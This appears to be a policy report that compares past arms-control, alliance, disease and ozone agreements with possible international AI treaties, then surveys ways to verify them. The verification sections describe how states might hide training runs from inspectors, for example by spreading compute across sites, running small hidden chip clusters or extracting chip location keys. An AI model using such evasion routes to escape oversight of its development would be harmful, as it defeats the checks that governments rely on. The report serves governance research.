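In 1983 Soviet leaders had a fear that Washington did not share. They suspected that the United States was planning a surprise attack, and had ordered their spies to look for signs of one. New American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany, from where they could hit Soviet targets within minutes. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. On 26 September the Soviet early-warning system reported five approaching American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. In November NATO rehearsed the release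 of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and the Soviet Union put some nuclear-armed aircraft on alert.

Some historians doubt that Moscow expected an attack. But a 1990 review for the American president concluded that the United States might have put relations on a "hair trigger" without realising it. The hotline didn't help, because Washington didn't know it had anything to explain.

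Reagan learned of the Soviet fears afterwards and took them seriously. In his diary that November, he wrote that someone ought to tell the Soviets nobody intended to attack them, and his speeches became milder. Yet the immediate result was less diplomacy. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles within two weeks of the exercise, when the new American missiles began to arrive.

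The treaty on those missiles came four years later, in December 1987, when Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Reagan had proposed much the same deal in 1981 and Moscow had refused, so fear alone can't explain the change. By 1987 the Soviet Union had a new leader in Gorbachev, who wanted to spend less on weapons and was willing to admit foreign inspectors.

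The two countries scrapped 2,692 missiles by 1991, the first time they had eliminated a whole class of nuclear weapon. This removed only a few percent of their warheads from service, and they could reuse the nuclear material. But cheating was much easier to prove under a complete ban than under a numerical limit, because a single missile of a banned type was proof, just as a single privately owned uranium plant would have been under the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme. Hatz cites a study of the treaty by Hickey, who concludes that future AI agreements will need a similarly clear technical difference between permitted and forbidden systems.

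The treaty did not last. The United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

### What has replaced New START?

The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal under which neither country would do anything drastic for six months while the two governments talked about a successor treaty.

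Those six months passed without one. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported on 5 August that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but that Washington preferred to seek a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

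On 19 November Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a three-way dialogue on nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 formula that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, so New START still has no binding replacement. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the statement also set no timetable, and that Putin said it would not force countries to comply.

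The old argument about who should disarm first has also returned. Trump told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building weapons, China asked whether he would give up 2,000 of his own. He said that was hard for him. The most hopeful sign was that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins any talks.

### Does a near-disaster produce cooperation?

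The usual account is that the Cuban missile crisis frightened the superpowers into the agreements of 1963, and that the war scare of 1983 led to the INF Treaty of 1987. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, correctly adds that the modest arms talks of the 1970s prepared the way for larger cuts later. To test whether fear leads to agreement, we also need to count the crises that produced no agreement and the agreements reached without a crisis.

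Some nuclear crises did not lead to agreement. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, a three-year pause in nuclear testing ended and the Soviet Union set off the largest bomb in history. In November 1979 an American computer mistakenly reported a massive Soviet attack, and two months later President Carter asked the Senate to set aside an arms treaty he had already signed, because Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan. States have also cooperated without a recent near-disaster. The IAEA began work in 1957 without one, and the first limits on long-range missiles came in 1972, a decade after the Cuban missile crisis, once the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States.

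The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 now, and most of that fall followed the end of the Cold War. If fear of the weapons had been enough to bring about these cuts, they should have come in 1963, when the fear was at its height. This supports the racing claim more than the shared-threat claim, since better relations led to far larger reductions than a common danger had.

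A crisis seems to help when an agreement is already half-written. By 1963 diplomats had spent five years on the test ban and knew exactly where they disagreed, so two frightened leaders only had to drop the part they couldn't settle. In 1983 no such draft existed. An AI accident would probably also make leaders more willing to sign what their officials had already prepared. But it could instead convince the weaker country that it must catch up, as the Cuban missile crisis convinced the Soviet Union.

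The Cuban missile crisis is also a lucky example, because it was terrifying but nobody fired a nuclear weapon. We can study such near-disasters because we survived them. States might lose control of a superintelligence without first having a near-disaster to warn them.

### Where the analogy fails

Nuclear tests are hard to hide. An explosion in the atmosphere spreads debris that other countries can collect, so the 1963 treaty needed no inspectors. Training a dangerous AI model leaves no comparable trace, and it can take place in a data centre that looks just like one serving customers.

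Missiles and silos are also easy to count. The superpowers agreed to limit launchers in 1972 partly because each could photograph the other's from space. A trained model is a file that its owner or a thief can copy, and satellites can't detect the copy.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives a good reply to both points by proposing to count chips instead. Frontier models need enormous data centres, and many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies. By contrast, each sensitive item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between six and 59 manufacturers. But Belfield's argument depends on the most capable models continuing to need vast computing power. Counting chips also doesn't show where a finished model has gone.

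In 1963 Kennedy and Khrushchev could stop nuclear tests by giving orders to their own governments. Private companies now do most of the advanced work on AI, so a president would first need the legal power to restrain them. That makes stopping the work harder but not impossible, since governments already control what private firms do with uranium and explosives.

AI's commercial value is a bigger problem. A missile earns its owner nothing, and scrapping it saves the cost of maintaining it. A model capable enough to frighten governments may also earn billions of dollars. Nuclear energy had civilian uses too, and the planners of 1946 refused to ban it outright because they hoped for cheap electricity. But those uses were few, so inspectors could visit a reactor without learning much about the rest of the economy. AI is spreading through nearly every industry and most military systems, so an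 inspector in a large data centre might see secrets unrelated to the agreement.

Nuclear rivals could also reach a point where they had enough weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that extra warheads add little once a state can retaliate after any attack, whereas they see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having. This may be the most serious difference for anyone who believes in the dominance doctrine. The superpowers could accept rough equality because neither could win a nuclear war, but a state that expects a slight lead in AI to give it a decisive advantage has no similar reason to stop.

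In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe did see some advantages for negotiators compared with 1946. They thought the great powers' interests conflicted less and that each power knew more about the others. The second point still holds, but the first is less convincing after four years of American chip controls.

One difference clearly favours agreement on AI. During the Cold War each government believed that its own weapons made it safer and that the other side's were the danger, whereas a government has reason to fear losing control of its own AI as well as its rival's. But this danger is harder to picture. The delegates who met in June 1946 had all seen what one bomb did to Hiroshima, while officials discussing how they might lose control of a superintelligence have to rely on forecasts and much smaller accidents.

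## Alliances, disease and the ozone layer as tests

Nuclear arms control is a single long case, involving mostly the same two governments and the same weapon. Rival states have also faced common enemies, epidemics and damage to the atmosphere. Sometimes they worked together closely, but during COVID-19 they mostly blamed each other. Comparing these episodes helps show which conditions matter for cooperation.

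### The alliance against Hitler

Nazi Germany threatened Britain and the Soviet Union for years before they joined forces against it. In the summer of 1939, British and French negotiators went to Moscow to discuss an alliance, but the talks failed, partly because Poland would not let Soviet troops cross its territory. In August Stalin signed a non-aggression pact with Hitler instead, and for nearly two years the Soviet Union sold Germany grain and oil while Germany fought Britain. In April 1941 Churchill warned Stalin that German forces were moving east. Stalin suspected a British trick to drag him into the war and dismissed the warning, along with many from his own spies.

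Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. That evening Churchill promised in a broadcast to give Russia all the help he could, but added that he took back nothing he had said against communism. Within three weeks Britain and the Soviet Union had agreed to help each other and not to make a separate peace. The United States began sending supplies later that year and joined the war in December, after Japan attacked it and Germany declared war on it.

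The allies went on distrusting each other. Stalin wanted the British and Americans to land in France in 1942. They didn't land until June 1944, and he suspected them of letting the Germans and Russians wear each other out. Harry Truman, then a senator, had suggested something similar in June 1941, saying the United States should help whichever side was losing. The United States and Britain also hid their atomic bomb project from the Soviet Union, which learned about it from spies.

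The war against Germany only postponed the Allies' dispute over Eastern Europe. In May 1945, the month Germany surrendered, Churchill had his military planners study a war against the Soviet Union. Three years later, Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin.

For AI, the worrying part of this history is the delay before June 1941. Stalin dismissed warnings of the danger from a government he distrusted, and only an attack convinced him. Chinese officials who heard an American warning about dangerous AI would have a similar reason to suspect a trick. The Soviet Union also had enough land and people to survive its mistake. States that lost control of a superintelligence might have no time to form an alliance afterwards.

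### Nixon and Mao

The United States and China had fought each other in Korea and still had no diplomatic relations two decades later. Their attitudes changed after March 1969, when Soviet and Chinese troops fought on an island in a border river. That summer a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear sites. Meanwhile, Mao had asked four of his marshals to assess China's position, and they judged the Soviet Union a greater threat than the United States. One of them, Chen Yi, suggested high-level talks with the Americans. President Nixon had his own reasons to talk, since he wanted a way out of Vietnam and more influence over Moscow.

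Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger flew to Beijing in secret in July 1971, and Nixon followed in February 1972. The communiqué at the end of Nixon's visit listed the two governments' disagreements side by side. In it, they also declared that neither sought to dominate Asia and that both opposed any attempt to do so by another country, by which they clearly meant the Soviet Union.

Each side gave up little in the agreement. Washington acknowledged that Chinese people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait considered the island part of China, and said it aimed to withdraw its forces from the island eventually. Neither country accepted any limit on its own weapons. After establishing full relations in 1979, they trusted each other enough to monitor Soviet missile tests together from stations in western China. Yet in 1975 Mao had complained to Kissinger that the Americans were climbing on China's shoulders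 to reach Moscow.

Unlike the alliance against Hitler, this partnership survived the loss of its common enemy. By the time the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States and China had trade as a second reason to get along. Thomas Friedman, writing in the Oman Observer, credits the 1972 summit with starting to bring China out of its economic isolation, a process that Deng Xiaoping greatly accelerated. Trade between the two countries kept growing long after they had stopped needing each other against Moscow. This is an argument against the claim that cooperation must end with the threat that began it, and it also makes the current separation of their chip industries look more harmful.

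Friedman wants the two countries to unite this time against small groups with AI, such as "two guys in a cave with a laptop". Such groups could do great harm, but Mao reversed twenty years of policy because China faced a bigger threat in 1969, a nuclear-armed enemy with a large army on its border. The threat from terrorists with AI would probably justify a hotline and some shared intelligence, much less than Friedman hopes for.

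### Smallpox

Smallpox killed about two million people a year as late as 1967. In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate it everywhere. The historian Manela explains in *A Pox on Your Narrative* that Zhdanov had practical reasons. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease at home by 1936 but still recorded hundreds of imported cases a year, and countries without smallpox had to keep vaccinating people in case it returned. Zhdanov offered 25 million doses of vaccine annually.

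The United States showed little enthusiasm because it was already paying for a campaign against malaria and saw smallpox as a Soviet project. The WHO adopted the goal in 1959 but gave the programme only $100,000 to $200,000 a year, one medical officer in Geneva, and four staff to cover every affected region.

Then the malaria campaign began to fail, as mosquitoes became resistant to DDT. Smallpox was an easier target because it had no animal carriers, its victims were easy to recognise, and one vaccine protected against it. The Vietnam War was also damaging America's reputation in poor countries, and Lyndon Johnson wanted a cheap and uncontroversial way to repair it. In May 1965 he committed the United States to ending smallpox within ten years.

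The full campaign against smallpox began in 1967, and the last natural case was recorded in 1977. American money and Soviet vaccine made the campaign possible. The Soviet Union provided nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses. The United States directly gave $25 million of the $98 million total cost and was also the largest donor to the WHO.

Rivalry helped produce this cooperation. Each superpower wanted to impress newly independent countries and could do so by vaccinating people. One American official argued that disease and poverty bred communism, so the United States should treat the sick to beat the Soviet Union. The WHO was useful partly because it could take the credit, which neither superpower would have wanted to give the other.

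Manela also thinks it helped that national leaders paid little attention once they had approved the campaign. Donald Henderson, the American who ran it from Geneva, settled problems quietly with his Soviet counterparts. When some Soviet vaccine was of poor quality, he avoided embarrassing Moscow in public. An AI agreement could not count on the same inattention, because presidents now follow the technology closely.

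The campaign was also an unusually good bargain. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study from a Washington think tank, puts total American spending on it at $32 million. The United States had been spending $15 million to $20 million a year on protection at home, so it recovered the money in about two years. Donors were still reluctant, which Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* attributes to free-riding among rich countries, since all of them would benefit whoever paid. According to *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, by the economist Barrett (2007), eradication "very nearly failed" even though the world gained more than $400 for every dollar it spent.

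The superpowers worked together against smallpox but still suspected each other of studying the virus as a weapon. Lev Sandakhchiev, who ran the Russian laboratory that still holds the virus, describes this suspicion in *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*. By 1984 only that laboratory and one in Atlanta kept samples. According to Indiana University Libraries' *Russia and the United States*, Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the Soviet biological weapons programme, reported that the programme expanded during the 1980s. Alibek said it produced weaponised smallpox. Eradication had made the virus a more effective weapon because most countries had stopped vaccinating against it.

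The same could happen with AI and terrorism. Washington and Beijing could sincerely cooperate to keep dangerous models away from terrorists while each used similar models to prepare attacks on the other.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which people used in spray cans and refrigerators, were rising through the atmosphere and destroying the ozone that blocks harmful sunlight. The OECD points out that CFCs do the same damage wherever people release them. The United States accounted for nearly half of world use, and American shoppers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half.

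Governments took much longer. The chief American negotiator, Benedick (2005), later told the Senate that few gamblers would have bet on the talks succeeding. But in September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve their use of CFCs. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the law professor Sunstein (2008) describes this as a compromise between an American proposal to cut use by 95 percent and a European one to freeze it. The main quarrel was therefore between allies. The Soviet Union mostly asked for permission to finish factories already in its five-year plan, and the others agreed.

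Sunstein thinks the Americans pressed so hard because their officials expected the country to gain even if nobody else acted. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country $21 billion. It put the benefits at $1,373 billion if the United States acted alone and $3,575 billion if others joined, mainly from preventing skin cancer. Even if the agency had overstated the benefits fiftyfold, those from acting alone would still have exceeded the cost. Restraint was therefore the best choice for the United States whatever other countries did, so it faced neither the prisoner's dilemma nor the trust dilemma described earlier.

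Industry had begun to change its position in 1986, as safe substitutes came closer. In a study of the agreement's causes, Maxwell (1997) argues that DuPont, the largest producer, was pursuing its own economic interests. It also faced the threat of regulation at home. A firm with a substitute to sell could hope to profit from a worldwide ban, whereas rules in one country alone would have given foreign competitors an advantage.

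Other countries had less to gain, so the treaty used trade rules to change their incentives. The UN Environment Programme's *Article 4* required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force, and later to stop importing products that contained them. Non-members could avoid the ban only by proving that they were complying with the treaty anyway. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* notes that the rules also kept industries from moving to non-member countries and selling back to members.

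Suppose a country saves 3 by staying outside a treaty and would lose 10 if its trade with all other countries ended. If treaty members account for a fifth of its trade, the country loses only 2 by staying out and will not join. Once they account for more than 30 percent, joining is better. If every country joins, nobody has to impose the penalty, so members lose little by threatening it. *Earth stewardship* describes the general effect as turning a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, in which states cooperate if enough others do. The Montreal Protocol took effect only after countries responsible for at least two-thirds of world CFC use had ratified it, so outsiders faced a large bloc from the first day.

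Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply. They also got money after further negotiations in London. China and India had held out, and Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, credits the treaty's success to talks between rich and poor countries that produced a fund and rules for sharing substitute technology. The fund began with $240 million, far less than the benefits Washington expected.

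The treaty has worked. Sunstein reports that emissions fell by more than 95 percent. The US weather and ocean agency, NOAA (2026), reported in November that unusual weather had made this year's Antarctic ozone hole the seventh largest in 48 years. But the hole would have been at least a million square miles larger if the chemicals had still been at their peak, reached in 2000, and the ozone layer should recover later this century.

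States have also detected cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for about five years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China. According to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*, two independent networks of air samplers then recorded a sharp fall between 2018 and 2019. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* suggests that prompt reporting, followed by action from China's industry and government, may have prevented a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery. Relations between Washington and Beijing were getting worse at the time, so a rule that outsiders can check may survive considerable hostility. The monitoring needs upkeep, however. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the World Meteorological Organization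 has warned that ground stations tracking the ozone layer are disappearing.

### COVID-19

COVID-19 worsened relations between the United States and China, even though the danger was undeniable. The WHO estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

At first, scientists shared what they knew. On 11 January 2020 a team in Shanghai led by Zhang Yongzhen published the virus's genetic sequence without official permission, and American researchers used it to design a vaccine within days. The Chinese authorities closed Zhang's laboratory the day after he published. Police in Wuhan had already reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues about the disease.

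Donald Trump at first praised China's efforts. By March, the virus was spreading in the United States and he was calling it "the Chinese virus", while a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had suggested that the US Army took it to Wuhan. Each government had a reason to blame the other, since its own citizens were asking why it had not protected them.

The WHO had helped the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate on smallpox, but during the COVID-19 pandemic it became a subject of dispute between the United States and China. According to CSIS, WHO staff tried to get information from a reluctant Chinese government without losing contact with it. The United States accused the WHO of being too close to China and temporarily stopped funding it. The UN Security Council did not call for a global ceasefire until July 2020, largely because American and Chinese diplomats argued over whether the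 resolution should mention the WHO.

Hostility between rivals explains only part of the failure. By April 2020, 80 countries and customs territories had restricted exports of masks, ventilators and other supplies, and France and Germany had kept masks from other European Union members. When vaccines arrived, rich countries bought most of the early doses. Friendly governments hoarded because a mask or vaccine they gave away would not protect their own people. The smallpox campaign did not require that sacrifice, because Soviet factories could make more vaccine than the country needed and neither superpower still had the disease at home.

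Rivals did compete to help poor countries, as they had in the 1960s. Chinese companies exported more than a billion vaccine doses, often to countries that could get little from the West. But the US military ran a secret social media campaign to discredit Chinese vaccines in the Philippines. During the Cold War each superpower could win credit by adding to a common effort, but in 2020 Washington tried to deny its rival credit, even at the risk of leaving people unprotected.

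Governments still disagree about where the COVID-19 virus came from. China has withheld information that WHO investigators asked for, so the investigators can't rule out either a natural origin or a laboratory accident.

The WHO's member states eventually negotiated a legally binding pandemic treaty, which they adopted on 20 May 2025. Russia was among the countries that abstained in the committee vote. The United States had withdrawn from the talks and has since left the WHO. Governments can't sign the treaty yet because it lacks an annex on pathogens. The annex would require countries to share dangerous viruses and their genetic data quickly, and would give them fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. Poorer countries don't want to hand over samples and then be the last to get vaccines.

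Negotiators failed to finish the pandemic agreement's annex by May 2026. A month later, in WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026), the WHO's director-general and Brazil's president urged world leaders to finish what the world had started. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reports that one of the agreement's architects was worried in September about further delay.

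Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported that the September talks were calm but reached no consensus. States still disagreed about what a government must do when it finds a pathogen, which laboratories and databases should take part, and even what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential. France's ambassador for global health, Anne-Claire Amprou, joined the leadership of the talks in November (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The new target is May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*), more than seven years after the pandemic began.

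### Comparing the cases

The table compares these cases with two dangers from AI. The scores are rough judgements. For the two alliances, "cause" means which country posed the danger.

| Case | Visibility of harm | Agreement on its cause | Cost of acting | Gain from defecting | Ability to check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance against Hitler | Very high after June 1941 | Full | Enormous | Low while Germany fought on | Good: each could see who was fighting | Victory, then hostility |
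| US-China opening, 1972 | High for China, moderate for the US | Full | Low | Moderate: a separate deal with Moscow | Moderate | Tacit alliance, then trade |
| Smallpox | High | Full | Low | Low: letting others pay | Good | Eradication |
| Ozone layer | Moderate | High | Low | Moderate, then low after the trade rules | Good | Emissions down over 95 percent |
| COVID-19 | Very high | Virus agreed, origin disputed | High | High: keeping scarce supplies | Poor | Blame and hoarding, some shared science |
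| AI: misuse by terrorists | Moderate | Fairly high | Low | Low | Moderate | Open |
| AI: loss of control | Low | Disputed | High | High if a lead is decisive | Poor so far | Open |

Highly visible harm is not enough to make rivals cooperate, since they failed to do so during COVID-19. Nor do the sacrifices required have to be small, since the allies of 1941 cooperated despite enormous ones. These two conclusions are fairly safe because a single counterexample can disprove a claim about what always happens.

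Five cases are too few to show how much each condition matters. Cooperation succeeded on both smallpox and the ozone layer, but both combined low costs, little to gain from defecting and good ways to check, so we can't tell whether all three conditions were necessary or one would have been enough. The conditions also affect each other. States had little to gain from cheating on CFCs partly because they had agreed on trade penalties, so the score for that condition is partly a result of cooperation.

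The record of cooperation looks better in hindsight than it was because people remember successes such as the smallpox campaign. CSIS counts seven attempts to eradicate a human disease, and all but the smallpox campaign have failed or remain unfinished. The polio campaign began in 1988, has cost more than $18 billion and continues. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change was less successful than the Montreal Protocol. Sunstein observes that the United States and Europe roughly swapped positions between the two treaties, with the United States resisting Kyoto. He attributes the change to what each expected to gain and lose. Daniel Magraw replies that the two problems also differ in other ways and that governments don't decide by costs and benefits alone.

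### Where AI fits

Smallpox is the closest case here to terrorist misuse of AI, because such misuse threatens both governments and neither gives up much by preventing it. Checking is harder than it was for smallpox, because a doctor can recognise an infected patient but nobody can easily see who has downloaded a model. A government would also give up more if it had to forbid its companies to release open-weight models, which are central to China's strategy for spreading its technology.

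Loss of control scores much worse, since its harm is still mostly a forecast. The ozone negotiators also relied on forecasts, but they predicted skin cancer, which doctors already knew, and scientists could estimate how many more cases a given loss of ozone would cause. Nobody can make a similar estimate for superintelligence. In laboratory games on collective risk, players stopped cooperating when they didn't know the threshold for disaster.

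Restraining AI would also cost far more than protecting the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol was expected to cost the United States $21 billion in total, or about $60 billion in today's money. Goldman Sachs forecasts that five American data-centre operators will spend about twelve times that amount this year. Their spending doesn't measure the cost of restraint, because companies that stopped building would keep the money, but investors would give up the larger returns they expect from it.

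The gain from defecting depends on which doctrine is right. If a small lead in AI brings dominance, a state would gain far more by defecting than any did by restricting mask exports. If it doesn't, the gain is closer to an ordinary commercial advantage, and the comparison with CFCs is more reasonable.

Negotiators could try to improve these scores, as the Montreal Protocol's negotiators did. Its trade penalties persuaded countries to join if they needed access to a large bloc of markets. Similar penalties might bring smaller countries into an agreement on AI, since most must import advanced chips. They would do little to force the United States or China to join, because those two have the largest AI industries and a bloc without either one would be weak. The ozone fund might be a better model. China joined once richer countries helped to pay for its switch away from ozone-depleting chemicals,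 and it might want compensation for accepting second place in AI, perhaps chips for civilian use. To supply them, Washington would have to give up part of the advantage that its export controls are meant to protect.

Substitutes would be harder to supply for superintelligence than for CFCs. A refrigerator keeps food just as cold without CFCs, so users gave up almost nothing. Specialised AI systems could probably provide many of the medical and scientific benefits that people hope to get from superintelligence, with less danger of losing control. But a government that wants superintelligence to dominate its rivals would not accept a safer system that couldn't do that.

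## What rivals can agree on and check

Two governments can both fear losing control of AI and still have good reasons not to sign an agreement. For an agreement to make sense, each must be able to detect cheating by the other early enough to respond, and be confident that cooperating won't give its rival an advantage.

### A treaty without inspectors

In the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and many other countries promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The treaty gave nobody the right to inspect a laboratory. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

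The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its weapons programme, hiding much of it inside Biopreparat, officially a civilian research organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

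The lack of inspections also hurt the side that kept its word. Ken Alibek, the programme's former deputy director, later said that he and his colleagues had not believed the United States' 1969 announcement that it was giving up biological weapons.

Negotiators spent years trying to add inspections to the treaty. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly because it feared that inspectors would learn the secrets of its drug companies and defence laboratories. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness that proves a state is complying can also make it less secure.

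### How much warning is enough?

Gan, an economist, models a pause agreed between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower gets most of its early progress by learning from the leader, so it would need 12 months to catch up once the leader paused. If the follower cheats, the leader has roughly that long to notice and react.

But in the model computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later advances faster. Two years into the pause, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring when there is less time to react, and once the follower could catch up in less than about 6.9 months, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. The pause reaches that point after almost 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last nearly 32 months, but if it cost twice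 as much, no pause would be worth agreeing to.

Gan stresses that these figures are illustrative, but the mechanism is plausible. It suggests that an agreement should limit chip production as well as use, since new chips shorten the warning time. It also complicates the finding that equal rivals can agree to pause at a lower level of fear. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

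### Finding the chips

Most plans for checking an AI agreement begin by counting chips, and new chips are fairly easy to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that only three companies make the fast memory they need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

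Chips that companies have already sold are the bigger problem. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but identified the buildings for only 15 percent of them. It was looking for large sites, so a government could do better. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect the search for hidden chips to be the first kind of check to fail. Satellites reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but smaller ones look like ordinary buildings.

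Even a small site can carry out a large training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations. By their figures, 1,000 hidden H100 chips could do that much in 12 days. They also estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, 37 chips could do the work of those 1,000.

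Chips could also report where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within four milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 400 kilometres away. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), nobody yet uses this method to enforce export controls, but existing technology would allow it. The method works only while the chip's key stays secret, because anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

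### Watching what the chips do

Inspectors could start visiting declared data centres almost immediately. They would count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. The IAEA monitors nuclear sites in a similar way, using more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Data centre inspections would show that the chips were there but not what they were computing.

To check for secret training runs, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that the owner log everything the chips do and that inspectors rerun samples of the work in a data centre both sides trust. If the logged work takes up nearly all of the chips' time, too little remains for a secret run. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a training run of 10²⁴ operations needs about 280,000. To rule out such a run, inspectors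 would have to account for more than 96 percent of the time, and the owner could still hide one by spreading it over several months or sites.

A simpler method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. This would hinder training much more than answering users' questions, because chips training a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips answering questions send out only a little text. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing equipment, although inspectors would have to guard the cables. The method would stop working if researchers found ways to train models over slow connections.

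More automatic monitoring is further off. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examine security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure their power use. They expect that states could get around all three until much more research is done. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips able to resist a government cheating in secret are two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site or the chips would have to be switched off.

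Even perfect monitoring would measure the size of a training run, not how dangerous the resulting model was. Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty could tell missile types apart by the neutrons they gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no similar measurement exists for AI.

### Informants and spies

Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal things that monitoring equipment misses, such as secret research and hidden sites. Baker and colleagues consider these methods the closest to ready because they need no new technology. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier work. That is few enough that inspectors could interview many of them and notice if some disappeared from public view.

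How well this works depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each of 200 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, there would be an 87 percent chance that at least one would report it. With 20 people, the chance would be only 18 percent. AI that can do more of the research will make violations easier to hide because fewer people will need to know about them. Such arithmetic can also mislead, because it assumes that people act independently. The Soviet weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, but fear and secrecy kept them from doing so.

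National intelligence agencies are already watching, and they don't need the rival's permission to look for the power lines and waste heat of a large data centre, intercept messages or recruit informants. Scher and colleagues suggest also visiting aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of electricity, to check that nobody has converted them into data centres. But spies may miss small sites, and a government that accuses its rival often can't show its evidence without exposing its sources.

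Inspectors, informants and spies could probably police the largest data centres today, but they could not give either government much confidence that its rival had no secret cluster of a thousand chips.

### Which safety research can rivals share?

Safety research may not be easier to agree on than limits. The United States and China care about relative gains as well as survival, as Brundage and Werner (2025) acknowledge in *America First Meets Safety First*, and safety research can affect both. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers made them safer and more useful.

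Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for research that would carry little risk of this kind. They asked whether cooperation would advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival more, expose secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm. They judged verification methods and shared protocols easier to work on together than infrastructure and evaluations:

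| Area | Could it improve a rival's AI? | Could it expose secrets? | Could it allow sabotage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Rarely | Yes, about chips and data-centre security | Yes, through hidden flaws that let a state fake compliance |
| Protocols and standards | Hardly, since they record what both sides know | Little, if they avoid military topics | Not directly, but states may bend standards in their favour |
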